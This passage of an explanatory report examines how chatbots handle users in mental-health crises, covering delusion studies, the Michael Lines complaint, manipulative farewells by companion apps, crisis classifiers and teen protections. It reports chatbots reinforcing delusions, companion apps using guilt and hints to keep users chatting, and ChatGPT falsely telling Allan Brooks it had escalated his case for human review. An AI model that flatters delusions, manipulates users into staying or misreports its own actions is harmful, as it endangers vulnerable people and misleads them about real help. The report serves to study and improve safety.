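The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. Models drifted from that character most when users pressed them to reflect on their own consciousness. In one example, Qwen 3 32B at first hedged about whether it was aware, then reinforced the user's growing belief in a new theory of AI sentience. The user mentioned during the conversation that relatives were worried. When the researchers reran the conversation with a cap on how far the internal activity could drift, the replies steered the user towards healthier behaviour. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a company that runs its own model could limit drift without shortening conversations.

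OpenAI has said its guardrails are less effective in longer conversations, according to the TechCrunch article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Most safety tests grade the reply to a single alarming message, so they would miss this decline.

### Fifteen models and thirty messages

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. They wrote 30 messages, one for each day, from a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man whose mild odd experiences gradually become psychotic ideas, including ideas about AI. In late 2025, they sent the messages in the same order to 15 models. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also noted when a model advised the man to use chatbots less or stop using them.

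| Models | First treated it as a possible illness | Days with advice to step away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

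The GPT-5.1 models identified the problem but offered their own support as the solution, with plenty of reassurance and no suggestion of a break. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only on day 3. The four models that never identified the illness gave more emotional support as the man got worse, which is roughly what a companion chatbot is designed to do.

Advising a user to disengage earlier is not always better. Sterna and colleagues count Claude Haiku 4.5 as a different kind of failure because it gave this advice on day 3, when the man had reported little that was clearly abnormal, and offered almost no comfort. Someone who gets that reply to a passing worry may move to a chatbot that agrees with them. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to combining support with advice to step away, though the raters agreed poorly on how supportive replies were.

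The study can't show that conversation length weakened the models' judgement. The messages became more alarming each day, so late recognition may only mean that a model needed a more obvious sign. Sending the day 15 message in a new chat and comparing the two replies would separate the effect of length from that of the more alarming messages. The study also tested each model in only one conversation, and none of the 15 models is a leading one at the end of 2026. A team can still copy the method cheaply and add the new-chat comparison.

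### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Prolonged use may also affect people without delusions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to choose their own topics, discuss a daily personal topic, such as what they were grateful for, or discuss a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. At the end, questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (for example, distress at being separated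 from it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Neither change is strong evidence of chatbots' effects, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. A holiday or a change of season could have caused both.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Dependence had the largest coefficient (0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness). But participants chose how long to chat, so the extra time may not have caused these outcomes. Someone having a bad month might both chat more and grow lonelier. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people who chat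 for hours a day.

At equal time spent, people in both voice groups finished less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. This result is hard to interpret because voice also made people use the chatbot for longer. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, compared with 4.4 by text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen typists with typical voice users, which partly undoes the randomisation. The advantage of voice also shrank among heavier users. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text, so a neutral voice evidently does not protect them.

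Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than free conversation did. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. The researchers suggest that these users may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions. A team that looked only for affectionate messages would miss this kind of reliance.

OpenAI also analysed nearly 40 million real interactions for the same project. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the vast majority of conversations showed no emotional engagement, and that a small group of heavy voice users accounted for much of the rest. These users were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

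A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did have a comparison group. Some participants talked to a companion chatbot and others played word games. Four weeks after the study, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued after it ended, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. So a companion chatbot is not especially habit-forming for people assigned to use one, but people who seek one out may be different. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots for companionship, and the link was stronger with more intense use, though unhappy people may use companions more.

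### What Michael Lines alleges

A chat can still have influence after it ends, because many products store details about the user and add them to later conversations. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over chats with GPT-4o. His account comes from a complaint written by his lawyers, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it.

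According to the complaint, Lines had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication by the autumn of 2024. OpenAI had turned memory on by default, and he left it on. In March 2025, during a manic episode, he wrote that he believed he was the "son of man" but worried that this was "a crazy delusion". ChatGPT's replies framed his doubt as part of a spiritual calling, and some later ones were written in the voice of Jesus. At the end of the month he attempted suicide and survived.

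The allegations most relevant to memory concern the weeks after that. On 8 April, while recovering, Lines asked ChatGPT to help him make sense of what had happened. ChatGPT referred to earlier conversations about a spiritual "unveiling", described him as divine, and brought up his dead mother. On 23 April he asked about nerve pain, and ChatGPT called his suffering "proof of your divinity" in a reply that, according to the complaint, drew on stored information. If this is accurate, ChatGPT repeated a delusion to him as part of his own history while he was trying to question it.

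OpenAI says its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). The case has other gaps. Religious delusions are common in mania even without a chatbot. A detail that resurfaced in April could have come from a saved memory or from an old chat that Lines had reopened, and the complaint doesn't make clear which. The commentator Markus Brinsa notes in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* that the sycophantic update of April 2025 can't explain chats from March, so undoing it would not have been enough.

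The complaint also gives a reason to keep some memory, because it argues that OpenAI's systems had stored his diagnosis and should have used it to protect him. Removing memory altogether would have removed the record of his delusion, but the chatbot would then have answered each grandiose message without the warning that he had bipolar disorder.

### Deciding what to store

A reasonable compromise is for the system to store preferences and plain facts freely, but to take care when storing a user's beliefs about having a special role or enemies. "The user is the son of man" is a dangerous entry. "On 1 March the user said he believed he was the son of man, and worried that this was a delusion" is much safer because it keeps the date, the speaker and the doubt. The system should never save the chatbot's own interpretations, because that would record a flattering remark as a fact about the user.

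These rules have drawbacks. The program that selects what to save will make mistakes, such as recording a novelist's plot as the novelist's own belief. Filtering out every religious statement would insult believers and make the chatbot less useful to them. A stored diagnosis could help with safety, but many people would not want a company to keep such sensitive information, so the product should ask before saving it.

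Letting users see and edit what is stored takes little effort and helps people correct mistakes. It does less for someone in the middle of a delusion, who will think the entries are accurate. Adler recounts that when Allan Brooks reported his experience to OpenAI, its support staff sent him instructions for changing his stored memories and the name ChatGPT used for him. By then he had recovered and was asking the company to investigate. Memory controls might be most useful at that stage if they let users delete everything from a chosen period, so that someone recovering from an episode in March could delete that month's memories without losing years of recipes and work.

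### Fresh chats and repeated instructions

Adler also advises companies to nudge users to start new chats more often, which OpenAI says it does, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. A new chat removes the chatbot's own earlier messages from the input. Those messages had the largest cumulative effect in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed.

Starting a new conversation also discards useful context. A programmer halfway through a repair, or a student on the fortieth page of an essay, would have to explain the work again. The product could carry a summary across, but a summary of a delusional conversation may state the delusion more clearly than the conversation did. Stored memory can also bring the delusion into the new conversation, so summaries and memory need the same rules. A nudge to start over based on length alone will mostly reach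 people with long projects. Combining length with other signs, such as growing claims about the user's importance, would be better.

Repeating the instructions during a chat is less disruptive, because the user need not notice. *Drift No More* (2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed its word limits in the second and third turns, as conflicting requests built up. When the limits were restated at the fourth turn, the model obeyed them again. Restoring a word limit is much easier than restoring sound judgement about a belief that 400 earlier messages have supported. *AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to the real problem by having simulated users, built from people's Reddit posts, talk to GPT-5, Llama and Qwen for 34 turns. Adjusting the models' replies according to a running score of delusional language reduced that language. It is unknown whether this would work with a real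 person.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions in August 2025. OpenAI described them as "gentle" and said it would keep adjusting their timing, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). The company also said it measures success by return visits rather than session length. Using that measure removes one reason to prolong a chat, but dependent users also return often.

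No public experiment seems to have tested whether these reminders make anyone stop. The nearest evidence is *FocusBuddy* (2026), in which 20 office workers used a water bottle with a virtual pet that prompted them to take healthy breaks. Eight complained that prompts came at bad moments, such as during a presentation. They could skip a prompt, but the pet then looked sad, and one participant said this made a short delay feel like a penalty. People asked for a snooze button and quiet hours. A chatbot should probably wait for a pause in the user's work before showing a reminder, and it should not act hurt if the user dismisses it.

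A company with millions of users could settle the main question in a few weeks with an A/B test. The test should measure more than when the session ends: whether users return within the hour, how much they chat between midnight and five, and how they rate their sleep. It should also report heavy users separately. If the reminders only teach people to click "Keep chatting", the company should find that out before relying on them as a safeguard. (Some laws now require reminders, which leaves less room to experiment.)

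### Questions, goodbyes and unprompted messages

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by ending every reply with a question. The Lines complaint objects to closings such as "What do you feel you are being called to do next?", which invite a person to build on the delusion. Some closing questions are useful, so banning them all would be a mistake. For example, a chatbot should be able to ask someone who wants to stop sertraline about side effects, because the answer changes the advice. A workable rule is that a reply may end with a question only if the chatbot needs the answer to help. A team can encourage this through training or the system prompt, and check it by counting how often replies to finished tasks end in a question mark.

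The best evidence on prolonging conversations concerns goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, more often in longer ones. They then had GPT-4o chat briefly with six companion apps, say goodbye 200 times per app, and record the replies.

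In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. In some replies, the chatbot accused the user of leaving too soon. In others, it claimed to need the user or described physically holding on to them. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

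To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
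|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

In the paper, manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, but from a very low base, and the largest gain in time was under a minute and a half. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity did when the chatbot's reply contained a hint, while the other manipulative replies drew short, often annoyed responses. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

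Customers will not reliably penalize a company for using the tactic that works best. Clinging and grabbing made people want to quit, but the hint kept them longest and did no measurable damage to the company. A team that tests farewells only for engagement and complaints would therefore choose the hint, so the team needs to rule it out in advance.

The participants were paid to have a single chat with a chatbot they didn't know. Guilt explained none of the effect on them, but it might work on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues found the hint equally effective after five minutes and after fifteen, but those chats were too short to show much about a year-long relationship. Lines's complaint alleges that when he tried to cut ties on 5 April, ChatGPT answered with long messages that drew him back in.

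A good farewell takes almost no effort to write. The kind version in the first experiment wished people a calm and peaceful day, and most of them left. It is reasonable to add a warning, such as "Your draft isn't saved yet," when the user would lose something by leaving.

Unprompted messages restart a conversation that the user chose to end a few hours earlier. Evidence on their effects is lacking, so the cautious default is to send only what the user has asked for, such as a nine o'clock reminder to take a tablet. A message like "I've been thinking about what you said last night" needlessly presents the chatbot as having an inner life, and it might arrive as the user is falling asleep.

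## Recognising a user in crisis and responding

The product has to detect when a user is in crisis, reply differently and, in the worst cases, bring in another person. Limits on memory, session length and notifications apply to everybody, and they do little to help a user at the moment he writes that he can't go on, or that his neighbours can hear his thoughts.

### From a message to a person

OpenAI has described much of its process for ChatGPT, which begins with programs that scan what people write. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A classifier typically scores a message or conversation for a category such as self-harm, and the company sets the score above which it triggers action.

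The mildest response to a user in crisis is to change the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions a router, a program that chooses which model answers, for sensitive conversations. The reply may also refer the user to a crisis line. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company referred users to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere.

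Sometimes the warning signs are spread over several chats. For example, a user might write on Monday that he wants to die, then start a new chat on Thursday to ask for help finding a home for his dog. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" that let ChatGPT connect the two chats. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

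In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe replies in self-harm cases rose by 39%. This is hard to judge without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that could make later replies needlessly cautious.

When OpenAI's systems flag an account for possible violence, trained staff read the conversation in context, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

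In 2025, OpenAI did not refer cases of suicide risk to the police. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that since May 2026 adults have been able to name a friend, relative or carer for the company to alert. If automatic systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to take less than an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message saying that self-harm came up, without quoting the chat.

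Neither the summaries nor Trusted Contact covers delusions on their own. Allan Brooks, who came to believe he could break the internet's encryption, might now get a more careful reply. But unless he also wrote about harming himself or someone else, these rules would not bring in another person.

Other companies have announced measures to help users at risk of suicide. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that looks for suicide risk in conversations with Claude and shows a banner with helplines. In 2024, Character.AI, which hosts companion characters, introduced a pop-up with a crisis line for users who type certain phrases about self-harm. Google's Gemini also directs people to crisis lines.

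### Replying to a delusion

Suppose a user writes, "The people next door have a machine that reads my thoughts through the wall. I haven't slept since Sunday." Here are four possible replies.

| Approach | Reply | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "That's a terrible violation. What have they heard so far?" | Confirms the belief and asks for more of it |
| Flat contradiction | "That is false. No such machine exists. You are having a delusion." | He defends the belief, or decides that the chatbot is on the neighbours' side |
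| Abrupt refusal | "I can't help with this. Please contact a mental health professional." | He is alone with the belief, and may look for a chatbot that agrees |
| Acknowledgement and a reality check | "That sounds frightening, and so many nights without sleep must make it harder. I don't think your neighbours can read your thoughts, because no machine can do that through a wall. Losing this much sleep can make ordinary things seem threatening, so please see a doctor today. Who could stay with you this evening?" | He has a reason to doubt, an explanation that doesn't insult him and something to do |

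The last reply follows what clinicians and mental health first aid courses usually teach, which is to take the fear seriously without pretending to share the belief or arguing about it. The chatbot disagrees once, plainly. If he insists, it should not keep debating the physics of brain scanning. It can say that they see this differently and return to the topics of sleep, safety and who is nearby. If he answers the closing question by saying he has nobody to call, he may need a crisis line instead.

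Clinicians developed this advice for conversations between people, and a chatbot is in a worse position. A nurse can see that a patient is shaking and can visit again the next day. Clinicians ask about the details of a delusion to judge how dangerous it is, but a chatbot that does the same may only help the user elaborate on it. The chatbot should still ask whether the user plans to confront the neighbours, because a yes would make the situation more urgent.

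A chatbot should plainly deny a user's belief only if the belief could not be true. "My ex-husband is tracking my phone" may well be true, and a chatbot that treats it as a symptom of mental illness could leave the user in danger. It is better for the chatbot to say that it can't tell whether he is, explain how to check the phone's settings and suggest a domestic abuse service.

Grandiose beliefs are harder to respond to because they are often pleasant. "That sounds frightening" would have made no sense to Brooks while he thought he was saving the world. A chatbot in that position also has to take back its earlier praise: "I told you this theory was a breakthrough. I had no basis for that, and I was wrong." This may upset him, but without it he would be weighing one message of doubt against a month of praise.

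### The October 2025 update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. OpenAI defined and measured the desired behaviour itself, so the figure measures how well the model follows the company's rules, not whether users did better.

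Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that 170 physicians and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI said in its post about the update that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. That is a smaller gain than the headline figure, though the two comparisons used different older models and different conversations. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of them would find fault with even a perfect model's responses.

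The MIT laboratory that ran a four-week trial with OpenAI found that a newer model responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

One of the improved replies still draws attention to the chatbot, which shows how hard old patterns are to remove. In an example Platformer printed, ChatGPT told an overly attached user that real people can surprise and challenge them, and that they deserved connection with others too. It then asked what made talking to it easier or better than talking to people. Platformer objected that this invites the user to compliment the chatbot. A therapist might ask the same question to learn what is missing from someone's friendships, but would have a plan for using the answer, and the session would end. Asking "Is there someone you used to enjoy talking to?"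 would serve the same purpose without making the chatbot the subject.

Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said experts remain unsure how best to handle suicide-related conversations. The disagreement among the clinicians supports this. But the journalist Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, rejected his answer. Reiley had found that ChatGPT discussed her daughter's worsening suicidal thoughts and helped edit her suicide note, and helping with a note is not among the responses experts are debating.

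### Fifteen wrong flags for every right one

A well-worded reply helps only if the system knows when to use it, and rare conditions are hard to detect without many false alarms. Take a million users in a week, of whom 700 are in a psychotic or manic crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the people in crisis, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. Then:

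- people in crisis whom it flags: 0.95 × 700 = 665
- other people whom it flags: 0.01 × 999,300 = 9,993
- share of flags that are right: 665 ÷ (665 + 9,993) = 6.2%

The classifier wrongly flags only one healthy user in a hundred, but healthy users outnumber those in crisis by more than 1,400 to one. The 9,993 healthy users might include a novelist writing a paranoid narrator, a nurse drafting notes and a woman asking how to help her brother.

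The company can require a higher score before it flags anyone. The second row below shows invented but plausible figures for the same classifier at this stricter setting.

| Setting | In crisis and flagged | In crisis and missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (95% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 665 | 35 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Strict (60% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity) | 420 | 280 | 100 | 81% |

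The strict setting misses eight times as many people in crisis as the sensitive one. A team can use both, with the sensitive setting triggering mild responses and the strict setting triggering severe ones.

The number of human reviewers needed depends heavily on this choice. Across ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the sensitive setting would produce about 12.8 million flags a week at the same rates. Reading them at five minutes each would take roughly 27,000 full-time reviewers, compared with about 1,300 for the strict setting. A second automatic check that reads the whole conversation could reduce the number further, but it would probably still wrongly flag some of the same novelists.

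### Matching the response to the evidence

A more careful reply is worthwhile even when only 6% of flags are right. A novelist flagged by mistake gets one slightly odd sentence, while a person in crisis may get help. But if a helpline number appears under every sad message, people learn to skip it. When the system is unsure, the chatbot should answer the question and also offer support.

If only 6% of flagged users are in crisis, about 15 of every 16 police visits would go to people who are not. Officers at the door can seem to confirm the fears of someone who believes he is being watched, and the visit itself can turn violent. Telling a relative is less drastic, but a false alarm could still embarrass the user or alert a controlling partner. OpenAI is therefore sensible to have a person check every Trusted Contact notification and to let users choose the contact.

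Human review reduces users' privacy. On the sensitive setting, reviewers would read the chats of fifteen people who did not need help for every one who did. Cox (2026) used leaked documents to report in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. That practice is separate from crisis review, but a user who hears of it may not care about the distinction.

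In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*, Data & Society researchers Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo argue that companies should stop training on private, high-risk conversations without explicit consent that users can withdraw. This rule would protect people when they are most vulnerable, but it would also leave developers with fewer real examples for building a better classifier. Reiley, by contrast, wants researchers to be able to study the chats of users who have died. Asking people for consent after they recover might satisfy both demands, though it would leave out people who never recover.

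Users who feel policed may stop confiding in the chatbot. The classifier that looks for signs of crisis then has less to detect, and the people who hide their thoughts best get the least help. This problem is worst with paranoia, because a user who suspects that strangers read his messages could be right. If he asks, the chatbot should tell him that automatic systems check chats for signs of danger and that staff may read the ones they flag, because a reassuring lie would be worse if he found out.

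### Flags that nobody acted on

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *New York Times* reporting carried by Khaleej Times.

The flags on Brooks's transcript came from Steven Adler, who ran OpenAI's classifiers over it months afterwards. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifier on chats in May 2025. The company may therefore never have produced warnings about Brooks, rather than having ignored them.

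Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. In a lawsuit over his death, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. According to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*, the system flagged multiple messages for self-harm but did not intervene. If so, a program was scoring the messages, but nobody had connected the scores to any action.

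A team can prevent that by deciding, for each threshold, what the product does next and who is responsible for it. Singh and Garofalo also propose audit trails that record when a system detected a risk, how it responded and where the response failed, so that independent reviewers can find the gaps. Such a log would have quickly settled the question about Brooks. It would also list a company's most vulnerable users, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

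Adding people to the process doesn't help if there are too few of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that trawls through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One member, called Sarah in the story, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. This sits awkwardly beside OpenAI's aim of reviewing Trusted Contact cases within an hour, but both could be true. The hour is a target for one kind of alert, which arises only when a user has signed up, and other flags may wait much longer. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how long each kind of case actually waits. (A team should also plan for what this reading does to the reviewers.)

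### Trusted contacts in practice

An opt-in alert protects only the people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact, ChatGPT's opt-in alert. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. The feature was not available in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

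Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said that ideally the company would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside had run focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, and they had asked for a very similar feature that would let them choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone very upset.

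Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was more doubtful that the feature would help people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may see naming a friend as burdening that friend further. A clinician can work through this with a patient and help choose the right person. Still, Lockman saw the feature as another chance for human support. A prompt during account setup would take a minute and reach many people on an ordinary day, before they feel like a burden.

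A similar arrangement could help with mania and psychosis. While they are well, some people with bipolar disorder write down the signs that they are becoming ill and whom to call. A product could let a user set it to message his sister after three nights of chatting until dawn. But as he became ill, he might come to distrust her and delete her from the settings, which Trusted Contact allows at any time. He could choose in advance to delay any removal by a few days. Some people would want that protection, though others would reasonably refuse to give up control.

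### False promises of help

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". It later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat.

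A false promise of this kind can stop someone from looking for real help, because they think it is already coming. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. The user later died in a confrontation with police that he had sought.

Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support staff. He described severe psychological harm and offered full transcripts. Support first sent instructions on changing his settings, then a generic message saying that chatbots make mistakes and advising him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. Adler is sympathetic about the volume of mail OpenAI receives, but a search for words like "psychological harm" would have been enough to route this message differently.

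More than a year after ChatGPT claimed an ability it lacked, NPR found the reverse error in its test. When the producer asked by voice about Trusted Contact, an existing ChatGPT feature, ChatGPT at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Both errors probably have the same cause. A language model produces plausible answers about its own product just as it does about anything else, and it has little information to base them on unless the developer supplies the facts.

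Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. The list should include what it can't do. For someone in Brooks's position, the system prompt could supply an answer such as "I can't alert anyone at the company. The report button below this message sends the conversation to staff, who may take a few days to read it. If you're in danger now, call emergency services." The company would then have to build the button and employ someone to read the reports.

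## Stricter versions for teenagers and rules for companion chatbots

Some companies place younger users under tighter limits. An adult can decide whether to name a trusted contact, but a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts may be unable to judge who ought to know. Separate limits protect a vulnerable group without restricting everyone else. But the company has to know which users are teenagers, and a teenager who wants the adult version can enter a false year of birth.

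### Estimating a user's age

According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT estimates a user's age with a machine learning model that uses stated age, account age, hours of activity, usage patterns and conversation topics. For example, a user who asks about algebra homework at four every weekday afternoon is probably a school student, but could be a teacher.

Errors in both directions are unavoidable. Suppose a million accounts carry an adult birth date, and 50,000 of them belong to teenagers. If the model spots 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (both rates are invented), then:

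- teenagers moved to the teen version: 0.90 × 50,000 = 45,000
- teenagers left in the adult version: 5,000
- adults moved to the teen version: 0.05 × 950,000 = 47,500

More than half of the people the model moves to the stricter version would be adults. This mistake does less harm than a needless police visit, since these adults can get the regular chatbot back by proving their age, in some countries with a government ID. It is a bigger problem for people who have no ID or who don't want a company to connect their name with what they type.

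Before it introduced parental controls in 2025, OpenAI promised to "take the safer route" and use the under-18 version when a user's age was uncertain, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its current practice is looser. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some added protections, but weaker ones than teenagers get.

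The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT would switch accounts to its teen version. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about puberty, middle-school coursework and needing lifts from their parents. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but no account moved to the teen version. The test covered half of OpenAI's two weeks, so the accounts might have switched later. But a parent who saw a reply mention the child's age would naturally assume that the protections were already on. A safer design would apply them as soon as a user claims to be 13 and check afterwards whether the claim was a joke.

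### What ChatGPT for Teens restricts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It adds instructions, classifiers and interface features to ordinary ChatGPT and is not a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists tighter safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. Teenagers cannot turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

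The rules on manner are stricter for teenagers than for adults. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The under-18 section of the Model Spec also bars it from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, implying that it has a physical presence, or role-playing violent or sexual scenes, even mild ones.

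Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and receive alerts about possible suicide risk, self-harm or violence. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in September. The alerts contain little detail, and parents cannot read the chats. This is a reasonable compromise, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything will confide somewhere else. A teenager can also unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

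A parent has to set all of this up. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* supports separate versions for minors in principle, but warns that most families get no help from parental controls because they don't understand or adopt them.

### The October 2026 tests

The institute had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch, for more than 4,000 in total. Of these, 390 were about mental health. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. The table shows how often the replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of help, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

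| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the fourth row. The drop in that row is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The drop in replies that named a hotline, about 20 prompts, is harder to dismiss as chance. It was steepest for depression, where the share of such replies fell from 63% to 3%. For psychosis, it halved from 64% to 32%.

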